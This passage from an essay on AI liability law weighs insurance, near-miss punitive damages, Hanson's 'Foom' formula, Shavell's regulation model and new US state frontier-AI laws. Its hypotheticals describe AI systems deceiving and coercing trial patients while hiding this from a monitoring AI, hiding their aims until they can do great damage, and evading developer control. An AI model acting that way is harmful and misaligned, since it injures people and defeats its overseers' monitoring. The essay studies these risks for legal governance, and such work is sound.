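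Unlike a driver, though, who already knows how to drive more safely, a developer may not know what to look for. Insurers also struggle with risks that nobody has thought of. Before September 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost insurers $32.5bn. By contrast, life insurers had long modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. An insurer might therefore price the general risk that a model will misbehave, but it is no better placed than the developer to predict a particular kind of emergent behaviour.

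Liability insurers can cut their costs by preventing harm or by helping policyholders avoid paying for it. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. He thinks strict liability makes such tactics less attractive because it leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may want every company to meet the customary standard but has little reason to pay for research that would raise it. In Trout's account, insurance therefore strengthens the case for strict liability, at least where the customary tests miss a lot.

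### What AI insurance covers

When Trout surveyed the market at the end of 2025, few policies mentioned AI. Brokers expected developers' ordinary policies for professional errors, physical injury and cyberattacks to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as hallucinations and copyright violations. Insurers had begun to write AI exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing some for generative AI. Nearly all policies already excluded nuclear harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so large AI disasters were mostly uninsured.

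Insurance that doesn't mention AI probably discourages monitoring, because the insurer pays for some of the harm but has not based the premium on the developer's models. If the policy excludes harm from AI, the developer has to pay for it. That restores a large company's reason to monitor, but a small company may be unable to pay.

Insurers could do more by making audits a condition of cover. Cyber insurers already require some customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Conditions like these require known safeguards, so by themselves they would give a developer little reason to search for behaviour that nobody has seen. To encourage that search, an insurer would have to check how well a developer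 investigates odd results. Courts find this hard to judge, but an insurer can inspect the developer before an accident, employ its own specialists and return the next year.

Trout expects insurers to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes and to refuse much more than $500m. He expects them to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured each year, compared with a typical 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for cyber cover. Even so, he would require the few leading developers to carry at least $2bn each for specified catastrophes. They could not use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive would do whatever its parent wanted. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't. If such an insurer charged 8 per cent instead of 10 when it trusted a developer's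 monitoring, that developer would save $40m a year on a $2bn policy.

That would pay for a sizeable monitoring team, but only if the insurer can tell good monitoring from bad. Trout accepts that insurers may have to rely on crude measures, such as a company's size and the sector that uses its products. Premiums set that way would make developers release less but would not reward them for monitoring more. Trout also says that no company seems able to buy more than about $20bn of cover, which is 2 per cent of a $1tn catastrophe.

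### Nuclear power

The closest precedent is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, clarified who would be liable, and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

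The pool employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that the surcharges match up with the nuclear regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. A 1981 study used the premiums to infer that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the government's best-known estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study compared both figures with the accident record and found the insurers' more accurate.

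This is good evidence that insurers with their own engineers can judge a dangerous technology, but weaker evidence that they made operators look harder for faults, because a federal regulator was inspecting the same plants. Reactors are also easier to inspect than language models, because an engineer can check a cooling system against its design.

Weil objects to using the Act as a model because it also limited the industry's liability and left the public to bear any losses above the limit. A limit weakens the incentive to monitor just as a shortage of assets does. If the law capped liability at $50m in the running example, a strictly liable developer would stop monitoring even if it had billions. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm, because companies probably stop adding precautions once damages pass some level. Weil replies in effect that regulators knew how to make reactors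 safe, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so developers should face the whole risk.

### Charging for a near miss

Weil would make developers pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophes too large to insure, in cases where the actual harm was small. He has developed this proposal since 2024 and still presents it with its two other parts, strict liability and compulsory insurance (Harvard College, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends a similar combination for some uses of AI.

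In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from the humans in charge and a second AI system monitoring it. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, a total of $10m. The jury decides that releasing a system like this carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1tn catastrophe, an expected harm of $2bn. It therefore awards each patient $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

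Suppose the company has $5bn, the trial had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, and $50m of testing before release would have revealed the deception and removed both risks. Under ordinary strict liability, not testing costs the company an average of $1m for harm to the patients and $10m for the risk of bankruptcy, so it doesn't test. The near-miss charge adds an average of $200m, so the company tests.

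That average charge of $200m is only a tenth of the $2bn of expected harm, because the company pays only if the trial goes wrong. To make the average charge equal the risk, the jury would have to award $20bn, four times what the company has. If the trial had only a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the average charge would be $20m and the company wouldn't test. A near-miss charge therefore works best when a dangerous model is likely to cause a small harm before a large one.

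Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the charge among victims:

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

S is one victim's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. Cₚ is the victim's own loss, and Cₜ is the total loss the company can be made to pay for. Eₚ measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Eₐ is the average of Eₚ over all the injuries. Suppose the system had also overcharged the trial's sponsor by $10m through bad arithmetic, and that fixing the arithmetic would do a fifth as much to prevent a catastrophe as fixing the deception. The patients would then receive about $1.67bn of the $2bn and the sponsor about $0.33bn, so the company would have far more reason to look for deception than for arithmetic mistakes.

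### Objections to near-miss damages

Nobody knows how to measure the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If one expert puts it at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.002 per cent, the charge is either $2bn or $20m, and at $20m the company in the example wouldn't test. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate, for each route to disaster, how likely the model is to be capable of it and to take it. He adds that regulators also have to estimate the risk, before anything has gone wrong. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil argues that juries need only be right on average. Average accuracy may be enough for deterrence if there are many cases, but perhaps not for a company that expects one at most.

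The estimate also depends on what the company knew or should have known. Weil defines N as the risk a reasonable person with that information would have seen at the time of release. A company that never tested its model will say it had no reason to suspect anything. The jury must then decide how much testing the company should have done, so the duty to investigate and its problems of proof return even under strict liability.

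American courts would also resist such large awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of emergent behaviour could seldom prove. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional, and Weil's example uses a ratio of 200 to 1. At nine times the harm, the charge would be $90m and would add only $9m to the average cost of not testing, far too little to justify $50m of tests. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives Weil some support, because the Court upheld $10m in punitive damages for $19,000 of harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more, but the potential victim in that case was the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, so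 a charge for endangering the whole country looks hard to defend. Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt his proposal on their own, and hopes that legislatures will, since a statute would at least give companies fair warning.

Some dangers may produce no near miss. A model that hid its aims until it could do great damage would never cause the smaller cases that punitive damages depend on. Weil accepts, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability has trouble with such risks. Companies might also remove the small failures without fixing the cause of the large one. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says this is why the formula should heavily weight how closely an injury is linked to the catastrophe. That helps only while some injuries remain, because a company that eliminates them all pays no punitive damages, however dangerous its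 model still is.

Near-miss damages would also give a developer a new reason not to record what its model does. The patients know that they are ill, but probably only the company's logs would show that the system deceived its monitor, and that evidence turns a $10m case into a $2bn one. If watching the system closely during the trial cut the chance of harm from 10 to 5 per cent but raised the chance that victims could prove the deception from 40 to 90 per cent, the company's expected damages would rise from $80m to $90m. Watching the system during the trial wouldn't lower the $2bn, because Weil's formula measures the risk at the time of release. A court could treat keeping a suspect system running as a new decision, but the company would still have created the evidence. Ramakrishnan's extra damages for failing to discover and disclose an incident might offset this, if they were large enough.

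### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal before Weil, in *Foom Liability* on Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson also expects many near misses for each disaster, and he too would combine strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages. But his jury would apply a fixed formula, D = (M + H) × Fᴺ, instead of estimating the chance of catastrophe. D is the damages, H is the harm done, and lawmakers choose M and F in advance. N is how many of eight listed conditions helped cause the harm. These include deliberate deception, stealing property, acting as an agent, fighting the owners for control, and "negligent owner monitoring".

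Suppose lawmakers set M at $10m and F at 3. If the drug trial involved an agent that deceived people, two conditions apply and the company owes $180m. If the company had also monitored the system negligently, it owes $540m. Unlike Weil's formula, Hanson's thus rewards monitoring directly.

Weil calls the formula arbitrary because it gives every condition equal weight, though many of them are matters of degree. A jury would also have to decide whether the monitoring was negligent, which brings back the problem of proving breach. But the formula partly offsets the incentive not to keep records. If the company had no logs, the patients might prove only that the system was an agent, but the jury could count the missing logs as negligent monitoring. The company would then owe $180m, the same as if it had monitored properly and its logs had revealed the deception. If the logs would also have revealed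 a theft, keeping them would raise the damages to $540m, so the company would still do better without them.

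## Liability together with legal duties to monitor

Insurance requirements and punitive damages both change what a developer expects to pay if something goes wrong. A legislature can also order developers to monitor their models and fine those that don't, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Many dangerous activities are already subject to both regulation and lawsuits. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983; final version 1984) explained why combining the two is usually better than using either alone.

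### A minimum standard with liability on top

Companies in the model differ in how much harm, h, they would do in an accident. Each company knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry. As in Shavell's earlier work, a company that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x).

A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. Its best choice is the level of care s that minimises s + p(s)E(h), where E(h) is the average harm. That level suits the average company, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

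Under strict liability, each company can use what it knows to choose its own level of care. But victims may not sue, and the company may be unable to pay. If victims sue with probability q and the company has assets y, it minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm an accident would cause. It takes too little care unless victims always sue and it can always pay. Companies that could cause more harm still take more care, until the harm exceeds their assets.

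When a legislature combines liability with a monitoring standard, each company takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. Liability leads the most dangerous companies to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability. The standard only has to suit the average company among those that would otherwise take less care than it requires.

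In Shavell's numerical example, the harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. Without liability, the best standard requires $86.12 of care. The table shows the results when he adds liability.

| Assets and chance of a suit | Better method if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Companies the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
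| $70,000, 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000, 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, liability adds nothing because it is too weak to make any company exceed the standard. If victims always sued and companies could always pay, the standard would be unnecessary.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something companies don't, such as a danger common to all of them. If companies underestimate that danger, the best regulatory standard is higher. A government institute that tests several developers' models could have this kind of knowledge. However, regulation costs money all the time, while courts cost money only after somebody has been harmed.

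### Ordering a developer to look

Liability has a great advantage in this model because each company knows its own risk. But an AI developer learns much of this only by monitoring, and until then it may be little better than a regulator at guessing the risk of a new AI system. A legal duty to monitor would therefore give developers the information that liability depends on.

Suppose the strictly liable developer in the running example has $45m, and that precautions don't reduce its assets. It expects to lose $9m if it doesn't monitor its model and $10.9m if it does, so it doesn't monitor. If the state is certain to fine it $2m for not monitoring, monitoring becomes the cheaper option.

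The state doesn't also have to order a fix unless the developer has less than about $33m. Fixing a dangerous model costs $30m and leaves a 10 per cent chance of losing the $45m, for an expected cost of $34.5m, while releasing it unfixed would cost the whole $45m. So with a large enough fine for not looking, strict liability makes any developer with more than about $33m both look and fix, whereas liability alone does so only above about $55.6m. A developer with less than $33m would find the danger and release the model anyway.

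Under the actual-knowledge rule, a developer that can pay for the harm owes nothing if it stays ignorant, while monitoring and fixing cost it $10m on average. A fine for failing to monitor has to exceed $10m to make monitoring worthwhile. A legal duty to monitor therefore needs much less enforcement under strict liability, which already gives the developer a reason to want the information.

A regulator also has less to prove than a victim. In an earlier example, a developer skipped a method with a 40 per cent chance of catching the danger, and the victim lost the case because the method probably wouldn't have prevented the injury. A regulator would only have to prove that the developer skipped a required test, and could do so before an accident. But it would have as much trouble as a court in judging how patiently someone read the transcripts.

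### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it lacked specificity, and later signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois enacted the first state law to require independent audits on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

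The three laws cover "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Law | What a large developer must look for | What it must report | Largest fine | Can victims sue under it? |
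|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, under a framework it writes and publishes | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | $1m per violation | It gives them no express right to |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same incidents, within 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for later violations | No |
| Illinois, framework and audits from 2028 | The same, with a yearly independent audit | The same incidents, within 72 hours, plus the audit findings | $1m, then $3m for later violations | No |
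| EU AI Act | Systemic risks, through model evaluation and adversarial testing | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Not for damages |

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as committing an unsupervised cyberattack or evading its developer's control. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

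The false tip to the Philadelphia police would fall far outside these definitions. A break-in at another company's servers that did only modest damage probably would too. A developer could also use the word "foreseeable" to argue that it had no duty to search for a danger nobody had imagined. The provision closest to requiring a general search for emergent behaviour concerns models that developers use internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that such a model circumvents oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments, by default every three months.

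The reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. In California, the 15 days run from discovery. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) starts the 72 hours when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar trigger. A developer that never reads its transcripts may therefore have nothing to report. This resembles the actual-knowledge rule, except that it affects reporting deadlines instead of damages.

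The published frameworks are supposed to prevent that, because a developer can be fined for failing to follow its own. But the developer decides what to promise, and a cautious lawyer would recommend promising less. A developer that promises to review a million transcripts a month and reviews half a million breaks the law, while one that promises to review a thousand and does so may well comply.

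Illinois's auditors could expose such a weak framework. They can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give them unredacted documents. Each auditor reports on the developer's compliance and internal controls, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the audit covers whether the developer has followed the rules, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

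The fines also fit badly with Shavell's model, in which a minimum standard matters most for companies that can't pay for the harm they do. All three states require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to developers with revenue above $500m. For a company of that size, a $1m fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU's fines are far heavier, and a developer with a turnover of €20bn could owe €600m.

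The European duties are also broader. The developer must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and document as well as report incidents. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which leaves a gap much like the one in American product liability.

Victims can't enforce any of the state duties directly. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits for violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California has no such clause, but only its attorney general can seek the fines. California does let safety staff sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. That protection might help with the kind of problem General Motors had, where employees were afraid to write things down.

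Each of the three state laws leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence. American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as a breach of due care if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. It is unclear whether laws that mostly concern publishing and reporting would count. In Europe, victims depend on national law and the new Product Liability Directive. The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that a breach of certain AI rules caused an injury, but abandoned it in 2025.

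### Whether compliance should protect a developer

If a developer has met its legal duties and its model still hurts someone, a court could treat its compliance as a complete defence, as evidence of care, or as irrelevant. In negligence cases, American courts usually treat it as evidence of care. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would similarly have let courts consider how rigorously a developer had investigated its model's risks, without making that decisive.

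Under strict liability, a developer must pay whether or not it complied with its legal duties. Shavell's model supports this rule, because a low minimum standard works only if liability makes dangerous companies exceed it. With complete immunity, every company would do exactly what the standard required. The regulator in his example would then have to raise the standard from $70 to $86.12, and the most dangerous companies would still take too little care.

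In the United States, federal regulation of medical products blocks some state-law suits but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law suits over medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over a drug's approved warning label, partly because the manufacturer remained responsible for the label after approval and could strengthen it. An AI developer that can update its model at any time looks more like the drug manufacturer in *Wyeth*.

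Several recent bills would limit AI developers' liability. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor relies on its model and makes a mistake. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limits, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would protect developers from liability for catastrophes they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. The law that Illinois enacted in July contains no such protection. Texas's safe harbour for violations a company finds through testing protects the company only against the state.

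An exception for recklessness can itself discourage monitoring, because a developer that ran the usual tests and stopped would be less exposed to liability than one that investigated further, found a possible danger and went ahead.

The best argument for a liability shield is that it reduces a developer's fear that its own records will be used to hold it liable. In principle, a company with immunity can therefore be open about its practices. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that companies could earn through audits and disclosure. A shield also gives developers a predictable standard, which negligence law has so far failed to provide.

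Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, outlines two such bargains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for complete or partial protection from suits. Alternatively, industry or a standards body could define good practice and protect companies that follow it. Other companies could try something different and insure against the consequences. Ball worries about the politics of a central regulator and about courts gradually eroding any protection.

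Developers may do only the minimum monitoring. In the earlier example of two $4m tests, a developer that had to use only one chose the test that missed half of all dangerous models, because finding fewer problems meant paying for fewer fixes. Immunity for using either test would have the same effect. The state could accept only the better test, but it would have to keep revising its list of accepted tests as methods improved.

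A partial shield would work better than a full one, because the developer would choose the better test without the state having to know which one that was. If a developer that used either test and fixed what it found still paid half of any damages, the better test would cost it $11m on average instead of $10m, and the worse one $12.5m instead of $7m. In this example, any share above a third is enough to make the better test less expensive for the developer. The developer would still prefer testing to the $20m it would expect to pay in full damages without it. Victims would recover only half their losses, though, unless another source paid the rest. Haykel's "net", a scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault, could do that.

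A legislature could instead protect compliant developers only from punitive damages. Victims would recover their full losses, and a developer under strict liability would still have a reason to choose the better test. It would also have less to fear from a memo showing that it had found a fault and judged it too small to fix.

### Liability or regulation as the main instrument

Weil wants liability to be the backbone of AI governance partly because people disagree so much about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to reach some agreement about the risk before it can impose strict safety rules, and rules written without that agreement may be useless or stifling. Liability doesn't need such agreement, since a company pays more if its systems turn out to do more harm. Weil adds that companies have little reason to do more than a rule requires or, under an approval system, to keep improving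 a product once it has passed.

Weil was answering Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation because he feared that companies would have to follow dozens of different state laws. Weil replied that strict liability requires no particular conduct, so companies would not have to act differently in each state. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025. The three state laws have turned out to be so similar that OpenAI has endorsed them as the foundation of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

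Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law will govern frontier AI for now, but calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Society depends on developers to discover what their models might do, and he thinks no change to liability rules by judges or legislators can fully remove developers' reason not to look. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to have power over how developers investigate. Illinois's auditors are a modest step in that direction, but they are far from having the power to direct an investigation.

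Weil's objection to regulation is much stronger against rules about how safe a model must be than against rules about monitoring. Legislators who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe can still agree that developers should keep logs, search them and let outsiders check the search, and a regulator can require this without knowing how dangerous a model is. Weil also says that federal law could coordinate liability with testing and disclosure requirements. The remaining practical disagreement is therefore mostly about whether liability would make developers monitor adequately without such rules. Ramakrishnan's point about incriminating records is a strong reason to doubt that it would.

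Ball is wary of both instruments. He thinks broad tort liability could badly damage the software industry, and that damages awards depend too much on luck. He would let developers and business customers divide the risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, in return for protection from tort suits. A florist might get generous cover from the developer and a hospital much less. Developers would publish basic information about their models, and independent evaluators would help customers compare them.

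This could reward monitoring, because a developer that understood its model could offer better terms, but mainly for risks that customers can see and bargain over. Ball suggests that contracts could also provide for outsiders, but a reader commenting on the essay objected that the hardest cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no such contract. Ball accepts that his scheme is unsuited to catastrophes, and says that liability does little to prevent them either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. For catastrophes, he would consider technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.
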